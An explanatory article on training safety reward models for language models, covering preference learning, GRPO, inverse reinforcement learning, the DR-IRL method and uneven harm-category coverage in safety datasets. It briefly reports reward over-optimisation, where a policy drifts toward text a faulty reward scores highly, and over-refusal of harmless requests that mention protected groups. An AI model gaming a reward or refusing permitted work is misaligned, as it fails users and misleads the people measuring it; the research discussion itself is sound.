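# Inverse reinforcement learning for safety reward models of language models, and the problem of unevenly covered harm categories

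## What does a safety reward model do, and what can it be learned from?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible answer and produces one by sampling from those probabilities, one word or piece of a word at a time. Developers first train it on a vast body of documents, much of it from the internet. The model learns information at this stage regardless of how it could be used, so a model trained on documents that describe card fraud can explain how to commit it. In a second stage, called alignment, developers adjust the probabilities so that the model follows instructions and declines requests that would hurt people.

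A safety reward model, used in this second stage, is a separate network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, high for a safe answer and low for a harmful one. Developers have the language model write many answers, score them with the reward model, and train the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The language model being trained is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and reward. Developers fit the scoring rule to data rather than writing it by hand, and they can use several kinds of data.

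A training example for DR-IRL, the method in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Reward Scaling for LLM Alignment* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2025), can show how the stages fit together. In it, a user says they are researching how to steal credit card information from the internet.

### Imitating a good answer

The plainest way to teach a model what to do with the card request is to give it a good reply to copy. A demonstration is a prompt paired with one answer for the model to imitate. Here the answer is a refusal, on the grounds that the theft is illegal and would harm others. Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the policy's parameters $\theta$ to make the demonstrated answers as probable as possible, by minimising

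$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the demonstrated answer, $D$ the dataset and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ the probability that the policy gives to that answer. If the policy gives the refusal a probability of 1%, the loss on this example is 4.6. At 50% it is 0.7.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) began this way with OpenAI's GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors, and their demonstration set had about 13,000 prompts. According to Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, models trained only by imitation usually do worse than models that are then trained against a reward, partly because a reward can lead the policy to good answers that no demonstration contains.

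### Learning a reward from comparisons

Reward models are usually trained on preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt and two answers, one marked as better. For the card request, the two answers might be a refusal and a working guide to phishing. Ouyang and colleagues collected many pairs at once by asking contractors to rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt. Ranking four answers yields six pairs, and ranking nine yields 36. Their comparison set covered about 33,000 prompts.

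To turn pairs into scores, developers need an assumption about how scores produce choices. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ depends on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. Suppose the reward model gives the refusal a 2 and the phishing guide a 0. The predicted chance that a person prefers the refusal is $\sigma(2)$, or 88%. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice. If the person chose the refusal, this loss is 0.13. If the scores were reversed, the loss would be 2.13, and the update would push the two scores towards the right order.

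The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding ten points to the score of every answer to the card request would leave the predictions unchanged, so a score from such a model ranks answers to one prompt but doesn't set a fixed threshold between safe and unsafe. Labels on single answers can provide that threshold. For *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its helpfulness reward model on 66,000 preference pairs, but trained its safety reward model on 106,000 prompts with answers labeled "safe" or "unsafe".

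Comparisons also depend on the judgement of the people who make them and on the instructions those people receive. The contractors who labelled data for Ouyang and colleagues agreed with one another about 73% of the time. When a user asked for something potentially harmful, the researchers prioritised helpfulness during training and put harmlessness and truthfulness first only in the final evaluation. The phishing guide could well have won its comparison under the training priority, so a reward model for safety needs data collected with safety as the criterion.

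### Training the policy against the reward

With a reward model in hand, developers search for the policy that earns the most reward, subject to a penalty for straying from a reference model. This is a fixed or rarely updated copy of the language model, typically the one that came out of supervised fine-tuning. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\, y\sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

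The term $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model. It is zero when the two agree. The number $\beta$ sets the penalty per unit of divergence.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy near the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring replies. Without the penalty, a policy can drift towards text that the reward model mistakenly scores highly, so the learned reward rises but the quality it is meant to measure does not. This failure is called reward over-optimisation.

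The objective has an exact solution, in which the best policy reweights the reference model by the exponential of the reward:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

$Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the card request has only two possible answers, the reference model refuses 20% of the time, and the reward for refusing is 2 points higher than for complying. The best policy then refuses 65% of the time with $\beta = 1$ and 93% of the time with $\beta = 0.5$. Lowering $\beta$ weakens the penalty, so the reward changes the policy more, even if the reward is faulty.

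Nobody can calculate $Z(x)$ for a real model, since it is a sum over every possible text, so developers approximate the solution by reinforcement learning. The effect can be large. Ouyang and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model through all these stages, and contractors preferred its answers to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on preference pairs, without training a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues solve the formula above for the reward and substitute the result into the Bradley-Terry loss, where $Z(x)$ cancels.

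### Scoring answers within a group

Methods that keep the reward model need some way to tell whether a score is good for the prompt in question. A reward of 0.7 may be excellent on a hard prompt and poor on an easy one. Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which trains an additional network, often about as large as the policy, to estimate what score to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper alternative, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO. It samples a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt and uses their average score as the yardstick. The advantage of answer $i$ is

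$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The table works this out for four answers to the card request, with invented rewards. Their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation 0.316.

| Answer | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses, explains why, offers advice on protecting cards | 0.9 | +0.4 | +1.26 |
| Refuses in one line | 0.7 | +0.2 | +0.63 |
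| Describes common scams in general terms | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.63 |
| Gives working instructions | 0.1 | −0.4 | −1.26 |

The update makes the two refusals more probable and the other two answers less probable, in proportion to each answer's advantage. Every token (piece of text) in an answer receives the same advantage. A clipping rule limits how much the policy gains from moving far in one step. The penalty for moving away from the reference model is added directly to the loss. *DeepSeekMath* used much larger groups of 64 answers per question.

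Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences in reward. Suppose the policy has improved and all four answers are now sound refusals, with rewards of 0.52, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.48. The differences and the standard deviation are both a twentieth of what they were, so the advantages are exactly those in the table. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes this as a bias towards prompts whose answers score nearly alike. In safety training, trivial differences between refusals can therefore count as much as the difference between refusing and helping a thief. How much weight to give each prompt is a design choice, and in plain GRPO this division determines it.

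### From behaviour back to reward

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for a reward that would explain examples of good behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a known reward and looks for the behaviour that earns the most of it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell presented the first algorithms for IRL in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They also identified its main difficulty, which they called degeneracy, meaning that many different rewards fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, because no behaviour then earns more than another. The refusal of the card request is the best possible answer under a reward for preventing theft, for brevity, or for refusing every request. Ng and Russell's remedy was to prefer rewards under which the observed behaviour outscores the alternatives by as much as possible.

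Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a more principled way to choose. They assumed that people do not always act perfectly, and that the probability of a course of action grows with the exponential of its reward:

$$P(\zeta) = \frac{e^{\text{reward}(\zeta)}}{Z}$$

where $\zeta$ is a whole sequence of choices, such as a route through a city. Among all the distributions that match the demonstrations on the measured features, this one has the greatest entropy, which is to say that it adds no further preferences of its own. Fitting the reward then becomes a matter of making the observed behaviour as probable as possible.

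Their test data came from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, over more than 100,000 miles of driving. The method adjusted the weights on features such as road type, speed and turns until the routes it predicted had the same mix of features as the drivers' own. On trips not used in training, its most likely route shared 79% of its distance with the one the driver took, compared with 72% for a model that assumed drivers take the fastest route.

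IRL can be applied to language models because the taxi formula has the same exponential form as the best policy under the penalised objective, which has answers in place of routes and the reference model as an extra factor. In its older, narrower sense, IRL uses only demonstrations as data, but some researchers use the term more widely. Van der Schaar and Sun, at the University of Cambridge, treat all of alignment as IRL, whether the reward comes from demonstrations, preferences or yes-or-no feedback.

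### Why use demonstrations for safety?

Demonstrations are attractive mostly because they are cheaper to collect than preference pairs. A preference pair requires two answers and a judgement between them, while a demonstration requires only one good answer, which for a harmful request can be a short refusal. Cheng and colleagues, who call preference labels costly, took harmful instructions from two existing datasets and had the language model itself write each refusal, preceded by a few reasoning steps of at most five words.

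Other researchers hold the opposite view on cost in general. Rafailov and colleagues note that people often find it easier to compare two answers than to write an expert one, and Zeng and colleagues write that demonstrations typically cost more than preference data. That is surely right for a legal memo or a difficult program. Refusals are unusual because a model can produce them in bulk, but a model can also judge which of two answers is safer, so much of the saving comes from automation and would apply to preference data too. A more lasting advantage of IRL is that it takes its bad examples from the policy's own output, so nobody has to find and grade a harmful answer to the card request.

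Easily obtained demonstrations can be poor ones. In one example from Cheng and colleagues, the demonstration responds to the claim that rural children are less clever than city children by declining to answer, citing a "language barrier" and calling the remark off-topic. Neither reason is true. Because training treats each demonstration as the right answer, a reward fitted to this one gives credit for a nonsensical excuse.

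### Harm categories and the long tail

Safety datasets usually sort their prompts into harm categories, or kinds of harmful request. Cheng and colleagues use seven: crime, physical harm, harm to mental health, insults, discrimination and other unfair treatment, violations of privacy or property, and breaches of ethics. The borders between categories are partly a matter of convention. For example, they put the card request under crime, though it would fit equally well under privacy and property.

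A long-tail hazard is a kind of harm with few examples in the data, though it may be much more serious than a common one. Cheng and colleagues argue that existing datasets oversample some categories and neglect such hazards, which leaves the reward model with few examples to learn from where a mistake could be serious.

DR-IRL uses a balanced set of demonstrations, with 1,000 harmful instructions in each of the seven categories, and fits a separate reward model to each category with IRL (a category reward model, called a "shadow reward model" in the paper). It then trains the policy with GRPO, multiplying the advantage of every answer to a prompt by a hardness coefficient. This coefficient depends on how much the policy's answer differs in meaning from the demonstration, and on how far apart the reward model scores the two.

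## How unevenly do safety datasets cover different kinds of harm, and what does that do to a reward model?

Cheng and colleagues claim that safety training data neglect long-tail hazards, but they cite only the audit in *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024). That audit covers test sets, which researchers use to check whether a finished model refuses harmful requests, not the data developers use to train models.

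### The audit of test sets

Xie and colleagues examined ten earlier datasets, whose lists of categories did not match. One had a broad class for "illegal items", while another separated theft from drug use. The researchers merged the lists, split the broad classes, and had GPT-4 assign each prompt to a class. Four of them read the prompts that fit no class and revised the list, repeating the process until all four were satisfied. The final list had 44 classes.

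A disproportionate share of the prompts were about fraud, computer intrusion, sexual content and social stereotypes. There were about a third as many prompts about self-harm as about fraud, and prompts about crimes against animals and leaks of personal information were also scarce.

In response, the researchers built a balanced test of 440 prompts, ten for each class, so a model loses as much for failing on self-harm as for failing on fraud. Many classes had too few prompts left after quality checks and deduplication, so the researchers wrote new ones. Only 26 of the 440 prompts are identical to an earlier one.

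DR-IRL's claim needs support from counts of training data rather than test data, because a skewed test can hide a weakness in a reward model but only skewed training data could cause it.

### Counts in training data

Such counts exist for several public datasets. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) released a large collection of questions and answers that annotators had sorted into 14 kinds of harm, and *SafeSteer* (2025) lists how many training examples fall under each. *BingoGuard* (2025) and *WildGuard* (2024) give similar counts for the data behind two moderation models, which are classifiers that flag harmful text. The figures below for WildGuard's dataset, WildGuardMix, combine plain prompts with adversarial ones, which disguise the request.

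| Training set | Most common harm | Fraud or nearest category | Self-harm or nearest category | Rarest harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | Violence and incitement: 79,544 | Financial and property crime: 28,769 | Self-harm: 2,024 | Child abuse: 1,664 |
| BingoGuard (prompts) | Hate and discrimination: 4,090 | Non-violent illegal activity: 3,894 | Self-harm: 327 | Intellectual property: 12 |
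| WildGuardMix | Stereotypes and discrimination: 6,343 | Fraud and illegal activities: 2,280 | Mental health and over-reliance: 1,813 | Material harm by misinformation: 1,482 |

BeaverTails has 14 examples of financial or property crime for each example of self-harm, and BingoGuard has 12 examples of non-violent illegal activity for each example of self-harm. In WildGuardMix the ratio is only 1.3. So Cheng and colleagues are right about some training sets but not all. In BeaverTails and BingoGuard, the skew is far larger than the threefold gap in the tests.

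The BeaverTails figures also overstate how much material there is, because they count annotations and several people annotated the same text. The full dataset has 333,963 annotations but 99,734 distinct question-and-answer pairs. If the same ratio holds for self-harm and annotators agreed, the 2,024 self-harm annotations come from about 600 distinct pairs.

Evenly spread counts can also be misleading, because they depend on where the categories begin and end. Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025), in *AEGIS2.0*, ran a topic analysis of WildGuardMix and concluded that it covers suicide, self-harm and child sexual abuse poorly. Many of its 1,813 prompts under "mental health and over-reliance" are evidently about other things. Their own dataset, built at Nvidia, also covers some harms thinly. Annotators could describe a harm in their own words when no category fitted, which produced nine more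 categories, all sparse.

### Where the skew comes from

Much of the unevenness comes from the source of the prompts. Ji, Liu and colleagues took the prompts for BeaverTails largely from a collection made by red-teamers, people who try to provoke a model into harmful answers. The mix of topics therefore depends on what the red-teamers thought of trying. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same group, notes that all of BeaverTails' prompts came from the internet and suggests that this may have produced a long tail of rare harm categories.

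Labelling adds to the skew. BeaverTails' annotators judged each question together with its answer, so a dangerous question with a safe answer counted as safe. The answers came from Alpaca-7B, a small model with weak safety training. If Alpaca refused most questions about some harm, that harm would look rare in the dataset even if red-teamers had asked about it often.

Broad categories also accumulate examples faster than narrow ones. BeaverTails' "violence" category includes detailed instructions for crimes that involve no physical force, which helps explain its size.

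Sometimes a category is small because the harm is rare. *MedGuardBench* (2026), a test of whether models catch unsafe prescriptions, has few examples involving tobacco, caffeine or body weight because these rarely make a prescription unsafe.

### Rare in the data, rare in use, or grave

A harm category can be rare in a dataset but common in users' requests, and neither frequency measures how much damage a bad answer could do. Discussions of long-tail hazards often conflate these three things. Child abuse is the rarest category in BeaverTails. But *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models refuse, reports that harmful prompts in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large public record of real chatbot conversations, are heavily concentrated in hate, sexual content and child sexual exploitation. A dataset with few examples of child abuse could leave a model poorly trained for requests it will receive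 often.

How often each kind of harm appears in users' prompts also varies between services. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) drew about 9,000 safety-related prompts from OpenAI's ChatGPT, and more than half concerned illicit wrongdoing. The two collections differ in their users, their categories and how researchers selected prompts, so neither shows how often people in general ask about each kind of harm.

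Severity needs to be graded separately from category, since most categories in PKU-SafeRLHF include minor, moderate and severe harm. Animal abuse, for instance, ranges from mistreating a single animal to wiping out a species. The dataset defines minor harm as harm that passes without outside help. Moderate harm needs a government or professional response, and severe harm affects whole groups and needs a national or international response. By these definitions, 13.5% of the unsafe answers are minor, 72.5% moderate and 14% severe. The scale is contestable, since it counts harm that may lead one person to suicide as moderate.

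DR-IRL uses the same number of examples for each harm category, which corrects only for scarcity. Developers can account for severity in the reward itself. Yuan and colleagues multiply an answer's helpfulness score by a safety score between 0 and 1, so a minor violation loses part of the reward and a severe one loses all of it, however many examples of that harm the dataset contains.

### What the skew does to a reward model

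Suppose a reward model learns from 10,000 preference pairs, 9,500 about fraud and 500 about self-harm. It judges a pair correctly when it gives the safer answer the higher score, so guessing would be right half the time. On similar pairs that it has not seen, in the same proportions, it is right 95% of the time on fraud and 60% on self-harm. Its pooled accuracy is

$$\frac{9{,}500 \times 0.95 + 500 \times 0.60}{10{,}000} = 93.25\%$$

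The average of the two categories is only 77.5%. A developer who looked at the pooled figure would be satisfied with a reward model that performs little better than chance on self-harm.

The same arithmetic affects training, because ordinary training minimises the average loss over all pairs, and 95% of them are about fraud. Raising accuracy on self-harm from 60% to 90% would correct 150 judgements and raise pooled accuracy by 1.5 points, but so would raising accuracy on fraud from 95% to about 96.6%. If the network can't easily do both, the average loss doesn't favour the improvement on self-harm.

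The reward model's errors then pass to the policy. When the reward model scores a harmful answer about self-harm above a safe one, GRPO can make the policy more likely to give the harmful answer.

### Reweighting, resampling and new examples

The simplest remedy is to make each self-harm example count for more. With inverse-frequency weights, the weight of an example in category $c$ is

$$w_c = \frac{N}{K\, n_c}$$

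where $N$ is the total number of examples, $K$ the number of categories and $n_c$ the number of examples in the category. A fraud example gets a weight of $10{,}000/(2 \times 9{,}500) = 0.53$, and a self-harm example gets $10{,}000/(2 \times 500) = 10$. Each category now has a total weight of 5,000. The improvement on self-harm from 60% to 90% is worth 15 points of weighted accuracy instead of 1.5, so training has a much stronger reason to pursue it.

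Resampling has nearly the same effect. The developer can draw each self-harm example 19 times as often as each fraud example, or keep only 500 fraud examples and lose any information the other 9,000 would add.

Neither method adds information about self-harm, because giving an example a weight of ten is equivalent to including ten identical copies. If all 500 prompts ask about self-harm openly, the reward model won't learn to recognise someone who only hints at it, whatever the weight. A large network may also memorise the 500 prompts. Reweighting magnifies labelling mistakes too, because one wrong self-harm label counts as much as 19 wrong fraud labels. Such mistakes are probably common, since annotators for BeaverTails agreed on whether an answer was safe 82% of the time, and on which of two answers was less harmful only 61% of the time.

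New examples can add information, whether people or models write them. For PKU-SafeRLHF, the researchers generated prompts separately for each category. They gave a language model 30 chosen examples per category, along with safety rules for the new prompts to break. The model wrote three prompts of increasing severity, and a model then added a plausible backstory to make the prompts longer and more varied. Language models wrote 78% of the final prompts this way. One of the generators was an "uncensored" model, trained to refuse less.

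With synthetic data, developers can make the number of examples in each category as even as they like. *BraveGuard* (2026), which trains safety classifiers for AI agents that operate computers, has between 243 and 276 generated tasks in each of 28 risk categories. The tasks in a category may still cover its risk poorly, because a generator can produce many versions of the same few ideas.

Ghosh and colleagues offer some evidence that synthetic examples can help. The model that wrote answers for their dataset complied with so many harmful requests that the data contained too few refusals. They had another model write 5,200 refusals and added them to their moderation model's training data. Its average score on four tests rose by 0.5 to 2.6 points out of 100, depending on how they described the harm categories to it. However, this corrected a shortage of refusals, not a shortage of examples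 of any particular kind of harm.

### A different imbalance, inside the preference pair

In *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) also tried to correct an imbalance in safety data, but the imbalance was between the two answers in a preference pair. They suspected that a model may understand one answer much better than the other and then learn to imitate or avoid that particular text without learning why one answer is better.

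To measure this, they estimated the mutual information between a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$:

$$I(x,y) = H(y) - H(y \mid x)$$

$H(y)$ is the model's average uncertainty about the next token without the prompt, and $H(y \mid x)$ is its uncertainty with the prompt. A large difference between them means that the prompt makes the answer much easier to predict. In 20,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, this difference often varied between the two answers. For unsafe prompts, it tended to be larger for the safe answer, perhaps because refusals are so alike.

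The researchers then split the pairs into a half with small gaps and a half with large gaps, and trained models on each with direct preference optimisation. Training on the large gaps produced a wider margin between the rewards of good and bad answers, but a worse model. The Mistral-7B model trained on small gaps scored 1.28 points higher on StrongREJECT, a test of resistance to harmful requests, and 4 points higher on XSTest, which checks for needless refusals as well as unsafe answers. The differences are modest, but they show that a model can fit its preference data better and still behave worse.

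Their remedy, Balanced DPO, gives less weight to the answer that the model grasps better. The weight of the preferred answer $y_w$ is

$$\lambda_w = \frac{2\, I(x,y_l)^{\alpha}}{I(x,y_w)^{\alpha} + I(x,y_l)^{\alpha}}$$

where $y_l$ is the rejected answer and $\alpha$ controls the strength of the correction. If $\alpha$ is 1 and the preferred answer has three times the mutual information of the rejected one, its weight falls from 1 to 0.5. Zhao and colleagues report a gain of 8% on StrongREJECT over the baseline methods for Qwen-2-7B. A dataset with the same number of pairs in every harm category could still have this problem, and one made up entirely of fraud could be free of it.

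### Does thin coverage weaken a model's behaviour?

The arithmetic shows how neglecting a category could do damage, but the evidence that it does is mostly indirect. *MedGuardBench* provides the most direct evidence. The categories with few samples (tobacco, caffeine and body weight) stayed difficult across 12 models. Scarcity probably contributed, but small categories also give noisy test scores, and some categories are inherently harder. The models easily learned to spot risks that a single phrase reveals, such as pregnancy. They had more trouble with allergies, which required several steps to connect the patient's history to the drug.

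The severity classifier in PKU-SafeRLHF had a pooled accuracy of 85%, which hid its weakness on severe and minor harms. It caught 85% of moderate harms, by far the largest group, but only 64% of severe harms and 47% of minor ones. Minor and severe harms are about equally common in the data, so something other than scarcity must explain why it caught a smaller share of the minor ones.

The evidence on neglected groups of people is harder to interpret because the pattern varies between models. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models and concluded that they protect prominent racial and religious groups strongly, to the point of refusing harmless requests that mention them, but protect disabled people much less. The clearest case is Airavata, an Indian model, which gave harmful answers to 9% of hateful prompts about mental disability, compared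 with 4.2% across all the groups in the same test. But DeepSeek-R1-7B did worst on prompts about Jewish people, one of the groups that the paper describes as overprotected.

The measurements also depend on which model judges the answers. Al Hasan and Biswas used two language models as judges, and these often disagreed about which answers were harmful. For Llama-3.1-8B, one judge put the rate of harmful answers at 0.11% and the other at 1.12%. That gap is wider than the differences between groups they report for the same model, which run from 0.04% to 0.20%.

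Al Hasan and Biswas think gaps in training data are the most likely cause of the uneven protection, but acknowledge that they can't verify this from the models' behaviour. If they are right, balancing the categories would not be enough, because a large category can still have too few examples about a particular group. Hate and discrimination is already the largest category in BingoGuard's training data, but it could still have too few examples about disability.

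Models may also refuse unevenly because of their developers' policies. In the tests by Xie and colleagues, nearly all models refused most requests for help with harassment, but only Gemini-1.5-flash consistently refused to give legal advice, perhaps because many developers are content for their models to discuss the law. None of these studies varied the number of training examples in one category while holding the rest fixed, so the claim that thin coverage causes weak behaviour remains a plausible conjecture.

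### Can refusal carry over from one harm to another?

A model that has learned to refuse fraud may also refuse some requests about self-harm if it has learned a general representation of harm. In *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) looked for such a representation in three language models. They wrote pairs of prompts that differ mainly in whether they are harmful, such as a plan for a hidden indoor farm that grows either illegal cannabis or heirloom tomatoes. For each of 11 harm categories, they averaged the difference in the model's internal activity between the harmful and harmless prompts to get a direction $v_c$ that represents that kind of harm. They also computed a general direction $v_g$ from the prompts in all the categories together.

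The researchers then removed the general part from each category's direction:

$$\tilde v_c = v_c - (v_c \cdot \hat v_g)\,\hat v_g$$

Here $\hat v_g$ is the general direction scaled to length one, and $\tilde v_c$ is the remainder specific to the category. If harm were a single idea, this remainder would carry only the category's topic. To test this, they added the remainder to a model's activations while it read a harmless instruction, then checked whether the model judged the instruction harmful or refused it.

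The remainders for hate and adult content made many harmless instructions seem harmful. Those for physical harm (which includes self-harm), child abuse, illegal activity and privacy had a smaller effect, and the rest had little or none. Judging an instruction harmful did not always lead to refusal. In Qwen2.5-7B, the remainder for hate raised the rate at which instructions were judged harmful by 61 percentage points but produced refusals only 1% of the time. The remainder for illegal activity raised that rate by just 5 points but produced refusals 7% of the time.

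Models therefore seem to have both a general concept of harm and knowledge of particular kinds. The general concept could let refusal learned in one category transfer to another, but the category-specific knowledge suggests that this transfer is incomplete. Park and colleagues studied models that were already trained, though, and did not test what a model learns about self-harm when its safety training covers only fraud.

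Classifiers provide more direct evidence. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) describes a small model that labels prompts as safe or unsafe, and reports that it remains robust on categories absent from its training data. On the AEGIS2.0 test, the model scored 87.5 out of 100 after training on AEGIS2.0 and still scored 82.1 after training on WildGuardMix, which Ghosh and colleagues criticised for its thin coverage of suicide and self-harm. These scores pool all categories, so performance on self-harm could have dropped by much more than five points. Labelling a prompt as unsafe is also easier than judging which of two answers to it is safer, which is what a reward model has to do.

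If recognition of harm carries over between categories, a shared reward model learns something about self-harm from the 9,500 fraud examples, and 500 self-harm examples may be enough for it to learn the rest. A reward model trained only on self-harm would have to learn everything from those 500. DR-IRL's separate reward models can't learn from other categories, so specialisation has to improve them enough to make up for that loss.

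## How does inverse reinforcement learning turn safe answers into a reward?

DR-IRL fits each category's reward model to 1,000 demonstrations, none of which is paired with a worse answer. The Bradley-Terry loss needs two answers, so it doesn't apply directly. In *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) developed a method that avoids this problem for general chat models. Cheng and colleagues use the reward-learning half of that method for each harm category.

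### The likelihood of a safe answer

The method treats a reward as a hypothesis about why someone gave the demonstrated answers. To test the hypothesis, one works out the best policy under that reward and checks how probable this policy makes the demonstrations. The best reward is the one that makes them most probable. With $\phi$ for the parameters of the reward model, the problem is

$$\max_{\phi}\; \ell(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\log \pi_\phi(y \mid x)\right]$$

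$$\text{where}\quad \pi_\phi = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\,\tilde y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r_\phi(x,\tilde y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The first line is the objective of supervised fine-tuning. The second line adds the constraint that the policy must be the best one for some reward. Solving this two-level problem directly would mean training a language model to completion after every small change to the reward.

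The inner problem has the exact solution given earlier, with $Z_\phi(x)$ as the normalising sum. Taking its logarithm gives

$$\log \pi_\phi(y \mid x) = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \frac{r_\phi(x,y)}{\beta} - \log Z_\phi(x)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the reward. The second grows with the score of the demonstrated answer, and the third grows with the scores of all possible answers, so the demonstrated answer has to score well relative to the others.

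In the card request example, there are two possible answers, the reference model refuses 20% of the time, and $\beta = 1$. If both answers have the same reward, the best policy is the same as the reference model, and the log probability of the refusal is −1.61. If the refusal's reward is 2 points higher, the best policy refuses 65% of the time, as before, and the log probability rises to −0.43.

### How single answers become comparisons

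Since nobody can compute $Z_\phi(x)$, Li and colleagues replace it using an identity:

$$\log Z_\phi(x) = \max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tilde y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{r_\phi(x,\tilde y)}{\beta}\right] - D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The policy that reaches this maximum is $\pi_\phi$ itself. Since $\log Z$ enters the likelihood with a minus sign, the maximum becomes a minimum, and the two-level problem turns into

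$$\max_{\phi}\,\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D,\;\tilde y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{r_\phi(x,y) - r_\phi(x,\tilde y)}{\beta} + D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\right]$$

The policy now supplies the second answer that the dataset lacks. Updates to the reward model widen the reward gap between the demonstration $y$ and the policy's own answer $\tilde y$. Updates to the policy narrow it, with a penalty for diverging from the reference model. In the card example with a 2-point difference, the inner minimum is 1.18, the sum of an expected gap of 0.70 and a divergence of 0.48. The log probability of the refusal rose by the same amount, from −1.61 to −0.43.

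The gradient for the reward model has the same contrast in it:

$$\nabla_\phi\, \ell(\phi) = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D,\;\tilde y\sim\pi_\phi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y) - \nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,\tilde y)\right]$$

Suppose each of the two answers to the card request has its own adjustable score. When the policy refuses 20% of the time, the average update raises the refusal's score and lowers the phishing guide's score, each with a strength of 0.8. When the policy refuses 93% of the time, the strength is 0.07. Whenever the policy writes the demonstrated refusal, the upward and downward changes to that refusal's score cancel, so the reward model learns mostly from prompts where the policy's answers still differ from the demonstrations.

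Zeng and colleagues show that preference learning is a special case of this form of inverse reinforcement learning. If the demonstration is compared with only one other answer, and the reference model gives both the same probability, the likelihood reduces to the Bradley-Terry formula.

### The alternating algorithm

Li and colleagues solve the max-min problem by updating the reward and the policy in turn. They call the algorithm reward-learning fine-tuning, or RFT.

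1. Draw prompts with their demonstrations, and have the current policy write its own answer to each prompt.
2. Update the reward model $K$ times, raising the scores of the demonstrations and lowering those of the policy's answers.
3. Train the policy against the new reward, with the usual penalty for leaving the reference model. Then return to the first step, for $T$ rounds in all.

Generating answers is slow, so in their experiments they set $T$ to 1. They trained the reward model once on the whole dataset, then trained the policy against it once. The reward model therefore learned only from answers that the policy wrote before the policy was trained, although it later scored quite different ones. Setting $T$ to 1 also means that their convergence guarantee no longer shows convergence. They prove that the gradient shrinks towards zero at a rate of $1/\sqrt{TK} + 1/T$, but the second term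 doesn't shrink when $T$ is fixed at 1.

For a fixed set of policy answers, the objective has no upper limit, because the reward model can always widen the gap between the rewards for the demonstration $y$ and the policy's answer $\tilde y$. Zeng and colleagues therefore apply the logistic function to the gap and minimise $-\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y) - r_\phi(x,\tilde y)\big)$, so that each further increase in the gap reduces the loss by less. This is the Bradley-Terry loss with the demonstration always as the preferred answer.

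That labelling is correct if the policy answers the card request with a phishing guide. If the policy also refuses, perhaps with better advice than the demonstration, the loss still treats its answer as worse. The reward model can then lower the loss only by learning incidental differences, such as wording or length.

### Leaving out the reward model

RFT needs two networks and costs about as much as learning from preferences in the standard way. Li and colleagues' second algorithm, implicit reward-learning fine-tuning (IRFT), trains only the policy. As in direct preference optimisation, the policy itself defines the reward:

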